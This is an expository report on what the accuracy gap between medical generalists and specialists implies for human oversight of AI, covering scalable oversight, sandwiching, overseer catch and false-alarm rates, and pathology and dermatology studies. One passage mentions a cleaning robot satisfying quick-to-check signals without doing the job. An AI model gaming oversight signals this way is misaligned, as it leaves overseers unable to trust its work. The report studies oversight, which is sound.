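# What the accuracy of medical specialists and generalists implies for the oversight of AI

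## The question and the argument from medicine

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, observe that people in many fields now treat it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. The practice is easy to justify when the person checking is better at the work than the system. But AI systems now match or beat trained people at a growing number of tasks, and on those tasks the person checking may be worse at the work than the system. Medical researchers have studied a similar arrangement for decades, because generalist doctors regularly decide cases that fall within a specialist's field.

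A primary care physician sees a patient with a brown, slightly raised patch on the forearm and photographs it. An AI model returns a diagnosis of seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, with a paragraph of reasons and advice against a biopsy. The clinic requires the physician to approve the text before it goes into the record. Suppose the model diagnoses skin conditions correctly more often than the physician does. The review can change the diagnosis only when the two disagree. When they disagree and one of them is right, it is more often the model, because the model is more accurate on the same cases. But the model is sometimes wrong, and the review is there to catch those errors. The question is how many of them the physician will catch, and how many correct diagnoses the physician will overturn.

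The supposition is realistic for some models and some tasks. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports a test of AMIE, a Google research system that holds diagnostic conversations and interprets images and documents. Specialists judged its diagnoses and management plans more appropriate than those of primary care physicians in all three fields tested, including dermatology. But in *Human expertise or artificial intelligence* (2026), four chatbots answered 25.0% of nail disorder cases correctly, compared with 70.6% for 17 dermatologists and 58.3% for residents (doctors still in specialist training).

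Some health services have begun to drop the doctor's check for narrow groups of patients. In England, 18 NHS trusts now use a system called DERM, which discharges people with harmless lesions without a dermatologist (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). Utah lets an AI program prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit (Vohnoutka, 2026, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*). That programme lasts one year and covers only mild-to-moderate acne (TechSpot, 2026, *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients*). Whether such steps are wise depends partly on how much the doctor's check added.

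A doctor's signature can also make someone accountable for a treatment decision, which has little to do with catching mistakes. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must stay accountable for these decisions however accurate AI becomes, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. That argument doesn't depend on whether the person who signs notices when the diagnosis is wrong, which is the question here.

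### How doctors divide the work and check each other

After medical school, most doctors train for several more years in one field, and a professional body certifies them in it. Primary care physicians (general practitioners, in Britain) train across fields and see patients with all kinds of problems. Skin problems account for about 20% of visits to general practitioners, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease Diagnosis in Primary Care* (2024). Way, Gupta and colleagues (2021) note in *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis* that primary care physicians, nurse practitioners and other non-dermatologists make the initial evaluation in most skin cases.

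In this report, a *specialist* is a doctor with certified training or a concentrated caseload in the field of the case. A *generalist* is a qualified doctor with neither. The same doctor can be either, depending on the case. A general pathologist, who examines tissue under a microscope, is a specialist to almost everyone else in the hospital, but counts as a generalist for a mole biopsy, because some pathologists examine little except skin.

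Doctors have three main ways of bringing a second person into a case. The most familiar is referral, in which a generalist sends the patient to a specialist, who does their own examination and either takes over or sends back advice. The general term for passing a case to a more expert reviewer, in medicine or AI, is *escalation*. Specialists are scarce. *Deep learning models across the range of skin disease* (2024) gives the average wait for a dermatologist in the United States as 36 days. Generalists therefore have to choose whom to refer, and they may never refer a patient whose cancer looks harmless to them.

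A second opinion is another doctor's view of the same case, requested by the patient or the first doctor. The second doctor often has the first one's notes, and seeing the first doctor's conclusion pulls the second towards it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. A *blinded second opinion* avoids this because the second doctor reviews the case without knowing what the first one concluded.

Specialists can re-read material that can be stored, such as biopsy slides and scans. When a cancer centre receives a patient from a smaller hospital, its own pathologists often review the original slides before surgery. Re-reading is convenient for research because it leaves a record of two readings of the same unchanged case.

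### Measuring a check

*Discordance* is the simplest thing to count in such a file. It is the share of cases in which two readers give different answers, regardless of who is right. To judge who is right, researchers need a *reference standard*, the answer that a study counts as correct, such as the consensus of an expert panel or the result of a later test. The *misclassification rate* is the share of readings that differ from that standard. A reading can be too severe (overinterpretation, as when a pathologist calls a harmless mole a melanoma) or too mild (underinterpretation). The *accuracy gap* is the difference between specialists' and generalists' shares of correct answers on the same cases.

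All of these describe people who answer cases. Checking needs its own measures. The *overseer* is the person who reviews an output and can accept, change or reject it. Gaube and colleagues define oversight by two activities, monitoring and intervening, and they separate the detection of errors from a more demanding goal, appropriate reliance, which means intervening on bad outputs while leaving good ones alone. Their worked example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, with a senior radiologist auditing the decisions. There the overseer is a specialist. In the forearm case the overseer is a generalist, and three rates describe how the review goes:

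- The *catch rate*, *s*, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects.
- The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects.
- The *correction rate*, *r*, is the share of rejected wrong outputs that the overseer replaces with a right answer.

Some invented numbers may help. Say the model diagnoses 100 patients and gets 90 right.

| | Model right (90) | Model wrong (10) |
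| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician accepts | 81 | 6 |
| Physician rejects | 9 | 4, of which the physician corrects 2 |

Here *s* is 4 out of 10, or 0.4; *f* is 9 out of 90, or 0.1; and *r* is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. If the physician puts a wrong diagnosis in place of each of the nine good ones, 83 patients end up with the right answer, seven fewer than if nobody had checked. (A physician who referred those nine patients would do less damage, at the price of nine appointments.)

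Two problems among reviewers affect these rates. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, and it lowers the catch rate. A *shared error* is a mistake that several reviewers make on the same case, so a vote among them does not remove it.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

AI researchers call the physician's predicament *scalable oversight*, though the term's meaning has changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced it to describe a user who is able to judge an AI's work but lacks the time. In the paper's example, a user could judge an office-cleaning robot's work well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. The designers therefore rely on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can satisfy these without doing the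 job.

By 2022 the emphasis had shifted to ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The term now also covers the proposed remedies, and the following sections use it to mean methods intended to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. In one such method, debate, AI systems argue for and against an answer and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, find no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.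 They also expect the older problem of time to arise first, with the volume of AI output overwhelming reviewers long before it exceeds expert understanding.

A remedy for lack of ability is hard to test, because if nobody can judge the model's work, nobody can tell whether the remedy succeeded. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this and named it *sandwiching*. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model, using whatever aids the researchers want to test. The more capable group takes no part until the end, when it marks the result. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the non-experts may not consult the experts, even through existing written materials, because the experiment imitates a future situation in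 which there are no experts to consult. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which applies the design to people who commission software without being able to check the code, gives the measure as the gap between what the model achieves under non-expert supervision and what it achieves under expert supervision.

Dermatology already has something close to a sandwich, with an AI model's accuracy falling between that of expert and less experienced physicians. Anriot and colleagues tested 652 physicians on a set of 1,117 cases, and expert dermatologists outperformed the best AI model, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. HCPLive (2026) reported that the model averaged 72.2% correct, while physicians with under three years of dermatology experience averaged 68.2%. These percentages measure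 diagnostic accuracy, not how well the less experienced physicians could have supervised the model.

Comparisons with medicine often start from Cotra's essay, which opens with an example about health. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had learned from a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it could give better health advice than people on Reddit or Facebook. By default it didn't, because it imitated a random internet user. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model does could get "the best health advice it can give", and how they could tell that they had received it.

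The essay then leaves medicine out of its three examples of sandwiching: people who cannot code supervising a coding model, people who know little economics or physics supervising a model that answers questions in those subjects, and people fluent in only one language supervising a translator. Bowman and colleagues turned the health example into a case of sandwiching, in which non-clinicians try to get only appropriate advice from a model and no clinician is involved at any point. The overseer is not a doctor in either text. The nearest thing is a comment under Cotra's essay that suggests the average family doctor as the standard for a medical AI to beat. Another commenter argues that the sandwich problem is centuries old, since a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract cannot judge the drafting, and that nobody has a good solution in practice.

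So using a generalist doctor as the overseer adds to Cotra's idea. It narrows the gap in knowledge between overseer and expert, because a primary care physician knows far more medicine than a stranger on Reddit. It also brings in many measurements that the essay did not use.

Cotra knew that sandwiching is no longer possible once a model is better than every available person. Cotra's guess is that aids which work while sandwiching is possible have a good chance of still working afterward. One way Cotra suggests to check this is to compare a stock-picking model trained on people's judgments with one trained on how the stocks later performed. Medical researchers use hindsight in much the same way when they take a later test result as the reference standard.

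### The argument in four premises

The argument from medicine to AI runs as follows.

1. Within a specialty, generalists are right less often than specialists.
2. Someone who is worse at reaching an answer is also worse at judging one.
3. Extra reviewers and referral do not close the gap.
4. People who oversee expert-level models stand to those models as generalists stand to specialists.

Therefore review by non-specialists leaves an error behind, and the medical figures allow an estimate of its size.

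Premise 1 is about the accuracy gap and by itself implies nothing about oversight, because the physician in the forearm case only has to notice if the model has misdiagnosed the patch, not diagnose it. Premise 2 connects the accuracy gap to oversight, but it is not true of every kind of work. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a large number can still check them by multiplying them together. The argument requires diagnosis, and expert work like it, to be harder to check than that. The estimate depends heavily on how much harder. A small loss of judgment would mean a catch rate slightly below a specialist's, while a large one could make the review harmful, as in the table above.

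The obvious reply is to add people. Three generalists could vote, or one could refer difficult cases to a more expert doctor. Voting helps to the extent that the three make different mistakes, and referral helps to the extent that the generalist can tell which cases are difficult. Premise 3 is that both do some good but do not bring the result up to the level of a specialist.

Premise 4 applies the figures to AI, and no study of doctors reading other doctors' work can establish it. Someone could accept all the medical findings about generalists and specialists and still think that a model's mistakes are easier or harder to spot than a dermatologist's.

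## What disagreement between doctors does and does not measure

Hospitals have published rates of disagreement between first and second doctors for decades. Most of these are discordance rates, which don't show which doctor was wrong or whether the mistake harmed the patient. A discordance rate alone therefore can't show that generalists are right less often than specialists.

### The Mayo Clinic referrals

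In a widely reported study, *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, Van Such and colleagues (2017) compared the referral and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred to the Mayo Clinic in 2009 and 2010. The two diagnoses were the same for 36 patients (12%). For 188 (66%) the final diagnosis was a refined version of the first, and for 62 (21%) it was distinctly different.

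In a video script for broadcasters, Mayo Clinic (2017) restated this as a claim that health care providers misdiagnose more than one patient in five. But James Naessens, who led the study, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says* that the 20% would not apply every time someone sees a doctor. The article also cites an estimate that about 5% of adults who seek outpatient care are misdiagnosed each year.

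The 21% is not an error rate for generalists, partly because referred patients are unusual. In *Family physicians referral decisions*, about 1 office visit in 20 (5.1%) led to a referral. If the Mayo percentage applied to every referral from 1,000 such visits, 11 of the 51 referred patients would end up with a distinctly different diagnosis, which is about 1% of everyone seen. That 1% isn't the error rate either, because nobody has checked the other 949 patients. If the family doctor was wrong about only 2% of them, those 19 mistakes would outnumber the 11 changed diagnoses. In Mayo Clinic's news release, Naessens raises the same worry about patients whose doctors never refer them.

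The Mayo doctors also made their diagnoses later, when they could order new tests and see how the illness had developed. A referral diagnosis is often a working label for a problem that the referring clinician hasn't solved and wants help with. A generalist with the same results might have changed the diagnosis too.

The study's only standard was Mayo's own final diagnosis, and the news release treats the difference between the two diagnoses as the level of diagnostic error. This assumes that the last opinion was right, so every difference counts against the person who made the referral. That person was often not a doctor, because the researchers took every patient sent by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant and an equal number sent by physicians. They found no significant difference between the groups. The patients went to Mayo's division of general internal medicine, so the study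 also isn't a clean comparison of generalists with specialists.

### How much the choice of cases matters

Referral studies can't show the size of the selection effect, because nobody re-examines the patients who stay with their own doctor. Pathologists can estimate it better, because laboratories keep the slides from both referred and unreferred cases. In *Epidemiological evaluation of concordance between initial diagnosis and central pathology review*, Lurkin, Ducimetière and colleagues (2010) set out to collect every new case of sarcoma in the Rhône-Alpes region of France for a year from March 2005. Sarcomas are rare cancers of bone, fat, muscle and other connective tissue. Soft-tissue sarcomas alone have more than 50 subtypes, and most pathologists have little experience of sarcomas.

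Two pathologists who worked only on sarcomas re-read 366 cases. They agreed fully with the first pathologist in 54% of them. In another 27%, they agreed that the tumour was a sarcoma but gave a different grade (a score for how aggressive the tumour looks) or subtype. In the remaining 19%, they diagnosed a different type of tumour or found no sarcoma.

The first pathologist had asked for an expert opinion in about half of the cases. The experts re-read the other half only because of the study.

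| | Pathologist asked for a second opinion (188 cases) | Pathologist did not ask (178 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full agreement | 43.6% | 65.7% |
| Partial agreement | 28.2% | 24.7% |
| Full discordance | 28.2% | 9.6% |

Full discordance was three times as common in cases where the pathologist had asked for an expert opinion. The experts' consultation files alone would have given a rate of 28%, compared with 19% across all the cases. The pathologists had asked mainly about difficult diagnoses and those that needed molecular analysis, so their requests did pick out harder cases, but they did not ask about 17 cases that turned out to be fully discordant.

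In the group where nobody had asked, 61 cases fell short of full agreement, and 37 of those differed only in grade. These differences arose mainly because the first pathologist had left the grade out. When these pathologists did grade a tumour, they were generally right. A missing grade can matter for treatment, but it is weak evidence of whether the pathologist could have judged the tumour correctly.

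Perrier, Rascle and colleagues (2018), in *The cost-saving effect of centralized histological reviews*, found the same pattern in a national series of 2,425 French patients from 2010, counting only disagreements about the main category of tumour. The disagreement rate was 21.5% when the local pathologist had asked for help, 7.4% when the case came in for routine review, and 4.6% when the first pathologist already belonged to the expert network.

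The same data contain an extreme example of selection. Local pathologists had called 56 of the tumours benign, and the experts disagreed with all 56 diagnoses. The network collected patients with a diagnosis or suspicion of sarcoma or a related tumour, so the table evidently left out lumps that both readers considered harmless. The 56 disagreements therefore don't show that local pathologists are always wrong when they call a tumour benign.

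Disagreement rates can be very low when a hospital re-reads every case. Johns Hopkins Hospital required a second reading of outside slides for patients who came to it for treatment. Kronz, Westra and Epstein (1999) report in *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* that the second reading changed 86 of 6,171 diagnoses, or 1.4%. They counted only changes with major consequences for treatment or prognosis, and left out changes of grade. The rate was 9.5% for serosal surfaces (the linings of the chest and abdomen) and 0.9% for bone and soft tissue, where most sarcomas arise. The American and French studies counted different things in different sets of cases, so the 0.9% does not show that American pathologists were many times better at sarcomas than French ones.

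### Two studies of the spine

*Second opinions for spinal surgery* (Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies of people with back or neck pain who were considering an operation, and rated the methods of 11 as poor. Two of the 12 studies recorded how often the first and second opinions gave the same diagnosis, which was 53% of the time in one and 96% in the other.

The 53% comes from *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* (Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues, 2017), a study of 485 patients in São Paulo to whom a spine surgeon had recommended surgery. A physiatrist (a specialist in rehabilitation) and a general orthopaedic surgeon then examined each patient without knowing the spine surgeon's diagnosis, and settled on their own. This blinded second opinion partly reversed the usual roles, because neither of the second pair operated on spines. The pair decided that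 87 of the patients had no spinal condition.

Lenza and colleagues say they can't know which opinion was more correct. They did not record how much time passed between the two, so some patients may have improved before the second. They say financial incentives in private surgery may have contributed. The second doctors were salaried staff who might have disputed private diagnoses to justify their importance, but Lenza and colleagues doubt this explains so large a discrepancy. Doctors can also easily disagree about back pain because in over 85% of patients with the non-specific kind, nobody can attribute it to a particular cause.

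The 96% comes from *Multidisciplinary Evaluation Leads to the Decreased Utilization of Lumbar Spine Fusion* (Yanamadala, Kim and colleagues, 2017). A conference of surgeons, pain specialists, physical therapists and others discussed 100 patients for whom an outside surgeon had recommended fusing vertebrae in the lower back. This is a much narrower group than the Brazilian one, which mixed neck and back complaints under a wide variety of labels. The doctors nearly always agreed about what was wrong with the patient, but the conference advised against surgery for 58 of the 100.

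Across the studies in the review, agreement on whether to operate ranged from 0%, among only 11 high-risk patients, to 83%, in a study by the neurosurgeon Epstein, who asked only whether the operation was necessary. Two years later Epstein reported 39%, but this time the second surgeon also had to agree with the extent of the operation and the route into the spine.

### What can be worked out from a disagreement rate

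Even if a study avoided all of these problems, and a specialist and a generalist read the same unselected cases with the same information, the disagreement rate wouldn't give the generalist's error rate.

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mole is a melanoma. The specialist is right with probability *a* and the generalist with probability *b*. Assume that their mistakes are independent, so that a case the specialist gets wrong is no more likely than any other to defeat the generalist. With only two possible answers, the readers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The specialist alone is right with probability *a*(1 − *b*), and the generalist alone with probability *b*(1 − *a*). The discordance *D* is the sum:

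*D* = *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.75, 1,000 cases divide up like this:

| | Generalist right | Generalist wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist right | 675 | 225 |
| Specialist wrong | 75 | 25 |

The readers disagree on 300 cases, so *D* is 30%. The generalist is wrong in 225 of these and the specialist in 75. Anyone who assumes that the specialist is always right will put the generalist's error rate at 30%, when it is 25%. Both readers also give the same wrong answer in 25 cases (2.5%). These look like confirmed diagnoses in the records, and comparing the two readings cannot reveal them.

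*D* alone doesn't determine *a* and *b*, because there is one equation and two unknowns. A specialist who is never wrong and a generalist who is right 70% of the time also disagree on 30% of cases, as do two readers who are each right about 81.6% of the time. Swapping *a* and *b* leaves *D* unchanged, so *D* doesn't show which doctor is more accurate either. If the specialist's accuracy is known from another source, the generalist's is *b* = (*a* − *D*)/(2*a* − 1), but only if the assumption of independence holds.

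It often won't hold, because some cases are hard for everyone. Keep the accuracies at 90% and 75%, and suppose that the generalist also misses everything the specialist misses. Discordance falls to 15%, and the cases that both get wrong rise to 10%. If the two never make a mistake on the same case, discordance rises to 35% and no errors stay hidden. So the same pair of accuracies can produce any discordance from 15% to 35%. (Questions with more than two answers complicate things further, because two doctors can then both be wrong and still disagree.)

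Finding out who was right in the disputed cases is more useful. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the specialist was right. For a yes-or-no question the accuracy gap is then

*a* − *b* = *D*(2*q* − 1)

because the cases that both get right, or both get wrong, add equally to the two scores and cancel out. In the example *q* is 225/300, or 0.75, and the gap is 0.30 × 0.5, or 15 points. This result doesn't depend on independence. It gives only the difference between the two doctors, though, and the errors they share stay hidden.

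Radiologists have measured something like *q*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Second-opinion gynecologic MRIs may prevent surgery* describes a study of gynaecological MRI scans in which subspecialist second readers were right in 103 of the 124 cases (83%) with a clinically relevant discrepancy. Health Imaging's *Oncologic neurorads giving second-opinion reads hit 100 percent correct rate* describes a study of cancer patients' scans in which second readers did even better. The specialist is usually right, but 83% is far enough from 100% to matter. The College of American Pathologists' *IDER FAQs* likewise states that "the second diagnosis is not always correct".

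### Deciding who was right

Researchers need a reference standard to settle a disagreement, but for most conditions no single test is free of error. They mainly use later events, laboratory tests or a panel of experts.

The most natural way to find out which doctor was right is to follow the patient. In the study that Health Imaging describes, Hatzoglou and colleagues used tissue samples, clinical assessment or at least three months of further scans to decide which radiology report was correct. But doctors treat patients in the meantime, and if a surgeon removes a mole, nobody will learn whether it would have spread. In São Paulo, patients who had surgery and patients who had physiotherapy and other conservative care were doing about equally well after a year. This doesn't show which of them needed an operation, because some of the surgical patients might have recovered without one.

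A molecular test looks for a genetic change that marks a particular disease, and it can correct even an expert's diagnosis made with a microscope. Kokkali, Boukovinas and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expert Pathology Review and Molecular Diagnostics*, had sarcoma specialists in Greece review 119 cases that other pathologists had diagnosed first. The specialists changed 37 diagnoses (31.1%). A laboratory then ran genetic tests on 110 specimens, and the results changed the diagnosis in 29 (26.4%). Most studies of this kind stop at the specialists' opinion, so they would have counted all of the specialists' diagnoses as correct. The tests can't fully replace the microscope, because only about 30–40% of sarcomas have a well-defined genetic change of this sort, and 17 of the specimens were unsuitable for testing.

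Much of medicine has no better reference standard than the consensus of a panel. The French sarcoma experts worked roughly this way, taking cases they couldn't settle to another expert or a monthly meeting. There is no agreed way to run a panel. *Use of expert panels to define the reference standard in diagnostic research* (2013), a systematic review, found that methods differed substantially between studies and were often reported unclearly. The method can affect the consensus, because members who discuss a case before writing down their own view can anchor on whoever speaks first.

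Panel members also agree with each other less than the word "consensus" suggests. In *Sarcomas in north west England* (Harris, Hartley and colleagues, 1991), five pathologists reviewed 413 registered sarcomas. How often each member agreed with the panel's final diagnosis varied a great deal, but it was always at least 65%. A member could therefore disagree with the panel's diagnosis in up to about a third of cases.

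An imperfect standard distorts the scores of everyone graded against it. Suppose again that the question is yes-or-no and mistakes are independent, and that a panel is right with probability *c*. A reader whose true accuracy is *a* will match the panel with probability *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), where the second term is the chance that both are wrong. If the panel is right 95% of the time, the specialist from the earlier example scores 86% instead of 90%, and the generalist scores 72.5% instead of 75%. The measured gap shrinks from 15 points to 13.5. A doctor or AI model that never made a mistake would score 95%, because correct answers would be marked wrong wherever the panel was wrong.

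Shared errors can instead widen the measured gap. Specialists and panel members often have the same training and habits, so they may well make the same mistakes. If the specialist in the example makes every mistake that the panel makes, the specialist's score rises to 95%. The generalist, whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, stays at 72.5%, and the measured gap grows to 22.5 points. Studies that mark breast and skin pathologists against a panel of leading specialists therefore call for some caution, but they are still far better evidence than discordance because they mark every reader against the same answer key.

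### From a wrong diagnosis to harm

Many errors do not change the patient's treatment. In the Greek study, the specialists changed 37 diagnoses, which led to a different treatment plan for 17 patients. *Assessing the value of second opinion pathology review*, which covers 4,239 second opinions, reports major disagreements that altered the patient's management (1%) separately from those that did not (3.7%).

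Whether a new diagnosis changes the treatment also depends on the treating doctor. In the gynaecological MRI study, two surgeons considered the same pairs of reports for 469 patients. One would have changed the treatment approach for 71 patients and the other for 60.

A change of treatment is only a proxy for harm. Measuring harm itself means tracking patients' health afterwards, which researchers have rarely done. Ferreira and colleagues found no study of spinal surgery that compared the health of people who had a second opinion with that of people who did not.

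## How much more accurate specialists are

Researchers can compare how often specialists and generalists are right by giving both groups the same cases and marking their answers against the same key. Pathologists have done this on the largest scale, because dozens of people can read the same slide.

### Breast biopsies

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) used 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont. The cases fell into four categories of rising severity: benign tissue; atypia, in which abnormal cells raise the woman's risk of later cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill the milk ducts but have not spread beyond them; and invasive cancer. Three internationally known breast pathologists read every case separately, then met to settle their disagreements. After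 that, 115 practising pathologists from eight states each read 60 of the cases, one slide per case. Most of the 115 were generalists. Only six had fellowship training in breast pathology, and breast specimens made up less than a tenth of the work for about half of the group.

The practising pathologists matched the panel's diagnosis in 75.3% of 6,900 readings. The three experts' own first readings, made before they conferred, matched it in 90.3%. The two groups were almost equally accurate on invasive cancer, at 96% and 97%, but on atypia the practising pathologists scored 48% and the experts 80%. When the practising pathologists got atypia wrong, their diagnosis was usually too mild. They called it benign in 35% of all their atypia readings, and DCIS or invasive cancer in 17%. They mistook invasive cancer for benign tissue in only 3 of 663 readings.

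The 90.3% figure overstates the experts' accuracy, because they helped to set the standard they were measured against. They were unanimous from the start on 180 cases, so 540 of their 720 readings automatically counted as correct. On the other 60 cases, only 110 of their 180 first readings (61%) matched the diagnosis they later agreed on.

Elmore and colleagues checked whether a few unusual diagnoses by the expert panel had lowered the practising pathologists' score. In 17 cases, the panel members had first disagreed and then settled on a diagnosis other than the practising pathologists' most common one. Using the pathologists' most common diagnosis as the correct answer in those cases, or dropping the cases, changed the results little. But Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's categories predict what happens to patients any better than the practising pathologists'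 do.

Comparing the practising pathologists with each other gives a smaller gap and avoids the problem of experts marking their own work. The 27 who had fellowship training or said their colleagues considered them experts scored 79%, and the other 88 scored 74%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week scored 80%, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. The gap between a typical generalist and the kind of specialist a hospital would consult is probably more than these 5 to 8 points but less than the panel's 15.

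Pathologists in routine practice disagree about the same diagnoses. In *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* (2014), Gomes, Porto and colleagues compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens with a review by one specialist in Brazil. Agreement was good for high-grade DCIS, but the specialist confirmed only 31 of the 74 original diagnoses of atypical ductal hyperplasia, a form of atypia. Doctors had sent all these specimens for a second opinion, so the figures are a poor measure of the accuracy gap.

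### Mole and melanoma biopsies

A study of skin biopsies makes a fairer comparison, because it had many specialists among its readers as well as on its panel. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, asked 187 pathologists in ten states to read 48 slides each, from a set of 240. Three experienced dermatopathologists (pathologists who specialise in skin) had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each slide. The readers' diagnoses went into five classes, according to the treatment they called for:

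- Class I: common or mildly abnormal moles, which need no more treatment.
- Class II: moderately abnormal ("dysplastic") moles, which a surgeon might cut out again with a narrow margin.
- Class III: severely dysplastic moles and melanoma in situ, a melanoma that has not yet grown into the deeper skin.
- Class IV: thin invasive melanomas.
- Class V: thicker invasive melanomas.

*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) groups the same readers by training. The 74 dermatopathologists had board certification or a fellowship in the field, and the 113 general pathologists had neither. Reading alone, general pathologists misclassified 52.8% of the cases and dermatopathologists 40.5%. For thin invasive melanoma, the rates were 66.2% and 43.5%. For benign lesions, the general pathologists did no worse than the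 specialists, misclassifying 6.5% compared with 9.7%.

The overall gap comes entirely from readings that were too mild. General pathologists underinterpreted 46.7% of cases and dermatopathologists 34.0%, while both groups overinterpreted about 6%. A reader who called every slide benign would get all the harmless moles right, so part of the gap may reflect a different threshold for calling a slide serious. Threshold can't explain all of it, because on thin melanomas the general pathologists erred more often in both directions. They placed 55.1% of them in too mild a class and 11.1% in too severe a class, compared with 37.4% and 6.1% for the dermatopathologists.

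An error rate of 52.8% doesn't describe a general pathologist's ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose many difficult cases. Class I made up 10% of the test set, but 83.1% of the biopsies of this kind in a large health plan in the Pacific Northwest. Using that plan's mix of cases, Elmore and colleagues estimated that an expert panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses in practice. The same weights, applied to the separate rates that Piepkorn and colleagues give for each group, produce these numbers for every 1,000 biopsies:

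| | General pathologists | Dermatopathologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too severe | 67 | 98 |
| Too mild | 102 | 76 |
| All misclassified (rounded separately) | 170 | 174 |

On this mix of biopsies, the two groups are about equally accurate overall, because dermatopathologists put fewer biopsies in too mild a class but more in too severe a class. They do better on invasive melanomas, where a mistake is most dangerous. Of the 41 in the 1,000 biopsies, general pathologists would put about 18 in too mild a class, and dermatopathologists about 13.

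The totals are uncertain because they depend heavily on the benign cases, and the test set had only 25 of them. The margins of error for the two groups' rates on those cases overlap. If both groups really misclassified benign lesions at the same rate, the dermatopathologists' lead would be about two percentage points, far less than the 12 points in the test.

The study also contains evidence of error that doesn't depend on the panel. At least eight months after the first round, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again without knowing it. They chose the same class 67% of the time. A pathologist who puts one slide in two different classes must be wrong at least once, so at least a sixth of these readings were wrong. Some of the errors therefore come from inconsistency, and knowing the rules better would not necessarily remove them.

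### Skin photographs and melanoma checks

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an online test of 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries. The test had 364 images of 46 skin diseases, though eight diseases accounted for 78% of the images. For each image, the doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely, before seeing a suggestion from an AI model. The main analysis covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who recognised an easy first image and answered at least ten times.

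The dermatologists included the correct disease in their three guesses 38% of the time, compared with 19% for the primary care physicians. Their first guesses were correct 27% and 14% of the time, respectively. The dermatologists did better on seven of the eight main diseases. In each group, 98% correctly diagnosed the easy first picture, which showed a woman with acne.

Both scores are low, and Groh and colleagues give two main reasons. The doctors had to type an answer instead of choosing from a list, so a random guess would almost never have been right. They also saw only a single image, whereas in a clinic they could have changed the lighting, looked at the rest of the skin and asked about symptoms and medical history.

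The choice of diseases probably made the test harder too. The researchers picked the eight main diseases partly because dermatologists expected them to show differences in accuracy between light and dark skin. The most frequent in the test was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that affects fewer than one person in 10,000. The scores therefore don't show how often primary care physicians misdiagnose the rashes they usually see. The labels also came mostly from atlases, textbooks and websites, and dermatologists confirmed them by eye, so specialists helped decide what counted as correct, as they did with the pathology panels.

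There is much more evidence on melanoma. Chen and colleagues pooled 100 studies of skin cancer diagnosis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Skin cancer diagnosis accuracy varies by physician*. Practical Dermatology's *Dermoscopy Raises Diagnostic Odds for Melanoma Accuracy* reports that, in the pooled results, experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy (examining the skin through a lit magnifier) identified 85.7% of melanomas (their sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 81.3% of other lesions (their specificity). Primary care physicians had a sensitivity of 49.5% and a specificity of 91.3%. Like the general pathologists, they missed more melanomas than the specialists but raised fewer false alarms.

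Suppose that 50 of 1,000 suspicious lesions are melanomas. At these rates, dermatologists would identify 43 of them and wrongly suspect 178 harmless lesions, while primary care physicians would identify 25 and wrongly suspect 83. The primary care physicians would classify more lesions correctly overall (892, compared with 815 for the dermatologists), but most patients would rather see the dermatologist. When a disease is rare, the overall share of correct answers is a poor measure of who is better at finding it.

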